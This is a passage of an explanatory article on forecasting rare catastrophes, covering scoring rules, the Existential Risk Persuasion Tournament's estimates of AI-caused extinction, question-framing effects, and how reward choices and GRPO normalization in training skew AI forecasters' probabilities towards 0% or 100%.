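| Rises by 1 point a year | 0.033 | 4.28 |
| Rises by 0.1 points a year | 0.0003 | 4.93 |

Lower scores are better. The score is proper for beliefs about the period before the cut-off, and it still works if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen. But it doesn't measure beliefs about what happens after the cut-off. With a ten-year cut-off, two forecasters who agree about the next ten years get the same score even if one expects a catastrophe by 2100 and the other considers it impossible.

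Scoring only events that have already happened rewards alarmists here too. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that failed at different times. Among the roughly 21% that failed within four months, a pessimist who systematically predicted early failures beat a forecaster who used the same information correctly. When they included every product and used a six-month cut-off, the forecaster who used the information correctly scored better.

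Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring method of this kind can give forecasters a strict incentive to report their true average expected date, because that average depends on what happens after the cut-off. Percentiles don't have this problem, so an organiser who wants to score AI forecasters in 2035 could ask for the date by which they see a 10% chance of a catastrophe, but not for their average expected date.

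## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show?

The Forecasting Research Institute put several of these ideas into practice in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although another of the institute's posts gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who are accurate on short-term questions tend to hold particular views about the distant future.

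### What the organisers rewarded

The tournament had 172 questions, some resolving within two years and others not until 2100. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They also wrote out their reasons, and each team summarised its members' main arguments.

Forecasters earned more for being accurate on near-term questions. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

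For each long-term question, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. According to the institute, only the predictions about other people counted towards the reciprocal score. A forecaster who thought extinction by AI had a 20% chance could say so without losing money, as long as they also predicted that most people would say much less. But nobody earned anything directly for getting their own long-term forecast right.

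### The estimates

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
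| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The expert figures in the first two rows come from AI experts, and those in the last two from experts in all fields. Most of the eightfold gap on extinction reflects disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe, for which AI experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, very roughly, that superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe had an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and AI experts 25%.

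Some of the disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. They defined it as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because some participants skipped this survey. The new question also covered extinction from any cause.) The ratio between the two medians fell from nine to six. It fell to three when the question was about AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Even if the two groups had agreed on when powerful AI would arrive, they would still have disagreed about how dangerous it was.

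In the teams' summaries, sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people, since millions live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. They also expected governments and armies to fight back. Forecasters with higher estimates pointed to how fast AI had recently progressed and to weapons it might use, such as engineered pathogens.

When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster could think that AI had less than a 1% chance of causing extinction and still want more work on preventing it.

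### Why so few minds changed

Morris reports that participants disagreed about extinction by AI nearly as much at the end of the tournament as at the beginning. The organisers had expected discussion to bring the groups closer together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, despite cash incentives for persuading others.

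To reach full agreement by moving from 0.38% to 3%, a careful reasoner would have needed evidence about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Few arguments about events in 2100 are that strong, especially for someone who has heard them before.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. They find the stalemate less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views rather than sifting it methodically, and if people do this more freely when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

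Moderate short-run forecasts combined with extreme long-run ones aren't necessarily a sign of bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans should expect little danger in 2024 and much more in 2080. The sceptics were also safe from embarrassment, since nobody would survive an extinction to correct them. That safety may well have influenced both groups' forecasts, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

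Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed more practical problems. One recalled waiting over a week for replies, forgetting the subject in the meantime, and never feeling connected to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls.

The comments also raise doubts about who took part. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. About 42% of experts, but only 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction by AI. The experts' 3% estimate might therefore be higher than that of a random sample of AI researchers.

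In 2024, The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, released two anonymous reviews of the tournament's working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of the reviews with the later journal article, lists data sharing, question framing and the choice of experts among the areas for improvement. According to this comparison, some revisions might reflect the reviewers' comments, but the article didn't adopt several major suggestions, such as adding more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal cautioned that the AI or the reviewers might have been mistaken.

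### Are people who predict others well also right about extinction?

Participants with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The fifth of superforecasters with the best scores gave a median probability of 0.088% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The fifth of AI experts with the best scores gave a 3% probability of an AI catastrophe, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

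These people may simply be better forecasters. The institute says there is evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. If their skill extends to forecasts for 2100, their lower estimates deserve more weight.

But reciprocal scoring may instead favour people who think like the majority, or who know the majority well. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have known their colleagues' opinions without knowing more about AI.

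The way a score measures distance can also favour low estimates. Suppose two people each assume that everyone else agrees with them, and one predicts a group median of 0.01% while the other predicts 3%. If the actual median is 0.38%, the squared error of the 3% prediction is about 50 times that of the 0.01% prediction. A score that compares ratios reverses the ranking, because the 3% prediction is too high by a factor of 8 and the 0.01% prediction is too low by a factor of 38. Like the Brier score, a reciprocal score that uses differences instead of ratios barely penalises people who guess far too low.

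Results on questions with known answers partly test whether participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave low estimates because they are good forecasters in general. If so, participants who did well on those questions should also tend to give low estimates.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. A summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the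 public, who scored about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants did not, however, beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

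Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
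| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying the factors for all four rows gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the questions aren't independent. Someone who expected AI in general to advance slowly would have got all four wrong for the same reason, so the true factor is probably much closer to that for a single question.

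The Olympiad result also needs some caution because participants were forecasting the year AI would win gold. In forecasts of timing, the earliest results tend to favour people who expected the event soon.

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected more technological change in their own fields than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. That may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

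The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so these results don't support the idea that good forecasters in general give lower estimates.

They don't rule it out either. It can take about a thousand questions to tell apart forecasters of 1% events. Many of the 38 questions were about more likely outcomes, but luck still had a large effect on the scores. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation of that size is barely distinguishable from zero.

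More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. But Morris notes that the two groups agreed on many short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the existential risks those questions were meant to help predict, so answers to such questions can't show who is right about 2100. In a later project, the institute asked 22 people with opposing views on AI to look for near-term questions that would change their minds. The worried participants gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave a 0.12% chance.

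### Todd's tally

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

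Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

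Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research especially quickly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Todd cites a range of 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

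Todd's tally is informal, and much of it tracks the same underlying trend, so it contains far fewer independent tests than forecasts. It is still a reason to doubt any low extinction estimate that relied on slow progress. Based on the survey after the tournament, a typical superforecaster would raise their estimate to about 1% if they became certain that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

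The AI experts' estimates of extinction could still be wrong. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. They predicted AI's effects on the wider economy much better than its abilities. An extinction forecast depends on both, and on how well people prevent disasters.

### One in twenty or one in 15 million?

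The wording of a question can change people's answers far more than months of debate did. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the researchers asked for the risk as "1 in X" and first showed ten examples of other probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president.

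| Extinction by 2100 | Asked as a percentage | Asked as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two sets of answers can't reflect the same belief. The percentage format may draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and the examples towards numbers in the millions. Because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the survey can't show how much each change affected the answers. It also doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth.

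It is unclear how far this applies to the tournament's participants. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could matter. If changing the format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 instead of 600,000, their 3% estimate would still fall to about one in 300,000.

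The framing of a question can affect experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions in the form "by what year will this have a 50% chance of having happened?" and others in the form "how likely is this within 25 years?" The researchers' answers differed systematically between the two forms on every prediction question, even though both forms concern the same beliefs, so the survey team averaged them. The XPT's participants may also have been anchored, because the background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

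According to Morris, people usually ignore very unlikely events and treat their probability as zero, but tend to exaggerate the probability when asked to think about one. An existential-risk tournament asks people to think about such events for months, so it may inflate their estimates.

The institute therefore planned to test whether skilled forecasters can handle very small probabilities. It would check whether their answers contradict each other and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. It also began testing new ways of asking, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. Such comparisons spare people from inventing a number with many zeros, but the survey of graduates suggests that the choice of comparison could affect the answer.

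A reader of Morris's post suggested asking forecasters for an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a narrower estimate. Another pointed out that the tournament set a very strict threshold for extinction, a fall from 8 billion people to 5,000, which means that 99.99994% of humanity dies. Many forecasters may have been imagining a loss of 99% or 99.99%. Asking about several intermediate thresholds would show whether they had noticed the difference.

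Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger one. Technologies that forecasters had rated as extremely safe would then face much stricter limits.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a carefully calculated probability can be far too low if the calculation contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. It gives the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound. The overall probability is then

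P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flawed argument adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, while the possibility of a sound one adds only about one in a billion. The reader should therefore put the overall risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

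A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading journals do. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, which put the chance of a disaster below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found the risk tiny.

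Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is close to zero, the true risk can be much higher but barely any lower. This is their reply to the objection that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Even if their own argument has a 90% chance of being wrong, they say, the reader in the example should still raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million. They recommend looking for several independent arguments, which are less likely to all fail.

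A forecaster's probability, unlike a calculated one, should already allow for the chance that the forecaster's reasoning is wrong. The formula can still help check whether it does. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million, to AI causing extinction by 2030. Suppose there was a 1% chance that they had badly misunderstood the danger, and that the true risk in that case was 1%. That possibility alone would contribute 0.01%, a hundred times their whole estimate. To defend one in a million, they would need to be extremely confident in their understanding of AI, yet they gave only a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad result that AI then achieved.

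The same check changes their estimate for 2100 much less. If there is a 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and the AI experts' 3% is right in that case, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 0.64%.

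## How does the choice of reward change an AI forecaster's tail estimates?

A developer can train an AI model to forecast by using a scoring rule as the reward. The training questions usually concern events after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it cannot recall the answers. The model reads news from before each event, reasons in writing and gives a probability.

The usual reward is the negative Brier score, because lower Brier scores are better and training maximizes reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses it to train models on a daily stream of live questions. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a model to search for evidence, uses the same reward plus 1. One reason it gives is that the Brier score is bounded, which keeps the training signal steady. But its questions all had market prices between 10% and 90%, so the model had no practice on events that traders gave a 1% chance.

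### From a score to a change in the model

Many of these systems use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times. Its answers differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
2. The scoring rule gives each answer a reward.
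3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each one.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards, and the reasoning behind them, become more likely. Answers with below-average rewards become less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question about a disaster twice, first with 0.2% and then with 2%. The gap between the two rewards depends on the outcome and the scoring rule:

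| What happens | Better answer | Gap in reward, Brier score | Gap in reward, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.2% | 0.0004 | 0.018 |
| Disaster | 2% | 0.036 | 2.3 |

For comparison, suppose a model forecasts an everyday event at 60% in one answer and 70% in another, and the event happens. The two answers' scores differ by 0.07 under the Brier score and 0.15 under the log score. So when no disaster happens, the disaster question provides less than a hundredth as much training signal as the everyday one under the Brier score, and about an eighth as much under the log score.

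Suppose an AI forecaster is being trained to choose between answering 2% and 0.2%. Each disaster pushes it towards 2%, and each question without a disaster pushes it towards 0.2%. One disaster outweighs about 90 questions without one under the Brier score, and about 127 under the log score. The 2% answer therefore earns more on average if the true probability is above 1.1% under the Brier score, or above 0.78% under the log score. With enough questions, training favours the answer with the higher average reward. With few questions, the result depends on chance, and if no disaster occurs, every question favours the lower answer.

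The model also learns only from differences between its own answers to a question. If it says 1% every time, each reward equals the average, so it learns nothing from that question, even if the disaster happens.

### Dividing by the spread

After subtracting the group's average reward from each reward, standard GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts every question on the same scale, but it removes the incentive a proper scoring rule gives the forecaster to report its true probabilities.

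With two answers, the rewards lie at equal distances above and below their average, and that distance is also their standard deviation. After the division, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The gaps of 0.0004 and 2.3 in the table become identical. If the disaster's true probability is p, the 2% answer gets +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, for an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

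Even if the true probability is exactly 2%, the average push on the 2% answer is −0.96, so training makes that answer less likely and the 0.2% answer more likely.

The same thing happens in larger groups if the answers are close together. Let m be the average answer, s the standard deviation of the answers, and q one of them. Over a narrow range, the reward is almost a straight line in q, which slopes upward if the event happens and downward if it does not. Dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels the steepness of the line and leaves only its direction. An answer q therefore gets (q − m)/s if the event happens and −(q − m)/s if it does not. Its average push is

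(2p − 1)(q − m)/s.

For any event with a probability below 50%, the formula gives a positive value for answers below the group's average and a negative value for answers above it, so the forecasts keep falling towards zero whether the event has a 40% chance or a 1% chance. Above 50%, they rise towards 100%. The formula is the same whichever proper scoring rule the developer chose.

Without the division, the average push is

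w(m)(p − m)(q − m),

where w is the scoring rule's weight function. It favours higher answers when the average is below p and lower answers when the average is above p, so the forecasts settle at the true probability. The weight function determines how strong the push is. At 1%, the push is about 50 times as strong under the log score as under the Brier score.

Ye and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers questions with several possible outcomes. With large groups of answers, the division is equivalent to training the model towards a different set of probabilities, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of the rewards for that outcome. For a yes-or-no question with closely spaced answers, their formula simplifies so that the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. A model that correctly forecasts 1%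 is therefore trained towards odds of 1/99 × 1/99, or a probability of about 0.01%. If its forecast moves to 0.1%, the target falls to about 0.001%. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) calls this a positive feedback loop.

### Forecasts that drift to 0% or 100%

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on artificial data. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers, and used the log score as the reward to train a very simple model to pick one of 99 probabilities from 1% to 99%. After training with standard GRPO, the model gave 1% to every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% to every category above it. Its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points without the division.

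Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether altering a particular gene would strongly affect a certain property of cells. Its forecast probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 29 percentage points when training divided by the spread of the rewards, and by 4 points when it didn't. Both versions were on the right side of 50% about equally often (67% and 68% of the time), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration. Two other training methods, which never divide by the spread, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

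*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model trained to forecast world events, using Polymarket questions and the Brier score as the reward. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division by the standard deviation of rewards. Many of the standard GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. For example, when asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model called the chance "extremely low, almost zero" and answered 0.000.

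That drop doesn't by itself prove that the first model was overconfident, since extreme forecasts are appropriate for some questions. The change also made the second model sometimes switch between English and Chinese or write gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text when they trained on a larger set of questions, and 13.1% of the resulting forecasts were in the extreme ranges.

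Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, in which the division was the only difference between each pair of training runs. They used a version of the Brier score for several outcomes, which runs from 0 to 2:

| Reward in training | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Lower scores are better. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division seems to have made its forecasts worse. Some of the gap in the first row came from invalid answers, which were more common with the division (121 of 3,188, against 3). But the gap remained when Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts. With the log score, invalid answers were equally rare in both runs. Again, the division had no significant effect on how often the model's top-ranked outcome was correct.

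Ge, Yin and colleagues argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives each question a suitable step size, and they prove that training then converges faster under certain assumptions. They tested this on artificial tasks and school mathematics problems. A mathematics answer is right or wrong no matter how often the developer checks it, so the division changes the size of a step but not its direction. A forecasting question could have gone either way, and the division rescales the two possible outcomes by different amounts, which can change the direction of the average step. The argument for dividing is therefore much weaker in forecasting, particularly for rare events, where the difference in scale is largest.

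Removing the division doesn't prevent every drift towards certainty. Lee, Yang and colleagues warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that a model can also drift towards 0% or 100% if it trains on the same questions for long enough. It may then be learning what happened instead of how to judge what was likely. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by showing their model each question only once, in chronological order.

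### Five proper rewards, one model

If a developer leaves out the division, every strictly proper rule gives the honest forecast the highest expected reward. With unlimited training, a perfectly flexible model should end up with the same probabilities under all of them. In practice, training is limited, and the rules differ in how strongly they correct errors at different probabilities.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of reward matters by training copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with five strictly proper rewards: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two rules from the beta family. The spherical score divides q, the probability given to the actual outcome, by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%, while Beta(2,8) puts more weight on lower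 probabilities.

The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and covered politics, economics, business, science and sports. Each asked about an event 7 to 90 days ahead. The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for testing. In training, they sampled eight answers per question, used a version of GRPO without the division, and kept all other settings the same. They left out a common penalty for moving too far from the original model because it would have added a second goal to the reward.

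Each trained model then answered every test question five times:

| Reward in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
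| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. The AUC is the chance that a question resolving "yes" got a higher forecast than one resolving "no".

Training with any of the five rewards significantly improved the Brier score. The log-trained and Brier-trained models each did best on the score they had trained on, but the Brier-trained model's lead in Brier score was only 0.0005. That lead means very little, because either model's improvement over the untrained one was about 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.012 to 0.031. The model trained with Beta(8,8) did worst and was barely better calibrated than the untrained model. The amount of reasoning may explain some of the differences, since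 answers averaged 2,692 tokens (short pieces of text) with Beta(8,8) and only 363 with the spherical score.

Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each model's improvement came from less bias, more information and less noise. A forecaster reduces bias by no longer giving probabilities that are too high or too low overall. It gains information when its forecasts follow real outcomes more closely, and reduces noise when they vary less for irrelevant reasons. The table gives each part as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and a negative number means the model got worse in that respect.

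| Reward in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

The log-trained and Brier-trained models improved by almost the same total, about 10%, but in different ways. The log-trained model gave steadier forecasts, while the Brier-trained model was better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The log-trained model might therefore suit someone who can ask only once, and the Brier-trained model someone who can average many answers, because averaging removes much of the noise. Taking the median of each model's five answers slightly increased the Brier-trained model's lead in Brier score, from 0.0005 to 0.0017.

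Training involves chance, so the same reward can produce different models. To check this, the researchers trained three models with each of these two rewards, using different random seeds:

| Average of three training runs | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reward | 0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.043 | 0.740 |
| Brier reward | 0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.066 | 0.740 |

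This time the log-trained models were slightly ahead even on the Brier score, and the difference in AUC disappeared. The calibration error of individual log-trained models ranged from 0.031 to 0.063, so results from a single run are unreliable, and the other three rewards had only one training run each. The models differed more consistently in how they improved, with the Brier-trained models again having more information and the log-trained models less bias and noise.

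### What the experiment leaves open about rare events

The experiment wasn't designed to study tail estimates. In the training set, 27% of questions resolved "yes", as did 28.5% in the test set. All the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained model, which improved their scores on questions like these. That doesn't show whether they would correctly give one disaster 1% and another 0.01%. The calibration measure wouldn't show this either, because it uses ten equal bins and groups all forecasts from zero to 10% together.

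Turtel and colleagues also clipped all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the rewards couldn't train a model to distinguish between risks below 0.1%. They acknowledge that the limit reduces the log score's penalty for overconfidence near zero.

Beta(2,8) looks like the natural choice for anyone worried about rare events, and Turtel and colleagues describe it as more sensitive to low-probability forecasts. Its weight function shows that this stops being true in the tail:

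w(t) = 72t(1 − t)⁷.

The factor of 72 makes the total weight equal to 1. A Brier score with the same total weight has a weight of 1 everywhere, which allows a direct comparison:

| Probability | Beta(2,8) weight | Brier weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1.5% | 0.97 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 3.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 1 |

Below about 1.5%, Beta(2,8) counts errors less than the Brier score does, and at 0.1% it gives them only a fourteenth of the weight. A forecaster who believes 1% but reports 0.1% has an expected loss of 0.000011 under Beta(2,8), compared with 0.000041 under the rescaled Brier score. (The Brier reward in the experiment had twice this weight, which would move the crossing point up to about 3.6%.)

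The first parameter, α, controls the weight near zero, which is roughly proportional to t^(α − 1). As t approaches zero, the weight grows only if α is below 1, and it vanishes if α is above 1. A developer who wants a beta rule that emphasises catastrophes therefore needs an α below 1. Of the five rewards in the experiment, only the log score gives errors near zero more weight than the Brier score does, and it had the best calibration. The researchers didn't report whether this advantage extended to very small probabilities.

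### Training on probabilities instead of outcomes

A scoring rule can also compare forecasts with an estimated probability, such as a market price, instead of an outcome, which removes much of the luck from the score. Suppose the market price is 1%, and the developer weights the log scores for "yes" and "no" by 1% and 99%. A model that answers 2% will then always score 0.005 higher than one that answers 0.2%, so the developer can correct the lower answer without waiting for a disaster.

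Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, compared two ways of rewarding a model on school mathematics problems whose answers were between 25 and 75. The first reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer. For the second, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage chance and rewarded the model according to a random "yes" or "no" drawn with that chance. After 512 problems, the model trained with the first reward was right about 75% of the time, and the model trained with the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for writing its answer in the right format was right about 67.5% of the time, so the random outcomes gave no improvement over that baseline.

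Levy then trained small models on 512 popular Polymarket questions, with the market price as the target. Their forecasts were closer to the market's than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier attempts to train on actual outcomes had failed, with the models settling on 50% for every question. Levy blames the noise in the outcomes, but Levy also divided by the spread in all these experiments. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets this and says it weakens the results from outcome-based training.

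Market prices have drawbacks as targets. Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained only to match the market will have difficulty beating it. They suggest relying on prices when there are few similar events to learn from, and on outcomes when there are many. That would favor prices for rare catastrophes, but traders who bet on extinction can't collect if they are right, and long waits for payouts distort prices in markets on other distant catastrophes. A model trained to match these prices would learn their distortions.

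Lee and colleagues also describe a compromise from earlier research, which counts a forecast as correct if it falls between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. For example, if the price is 60% and the event happens, anything from 60% to 75% counts as correct. For a disaster priced at 1% that doesn't happen, every forecast from zero to 1% would count as correct, so a model would learn nothing about the difference between 1% and one in a million.

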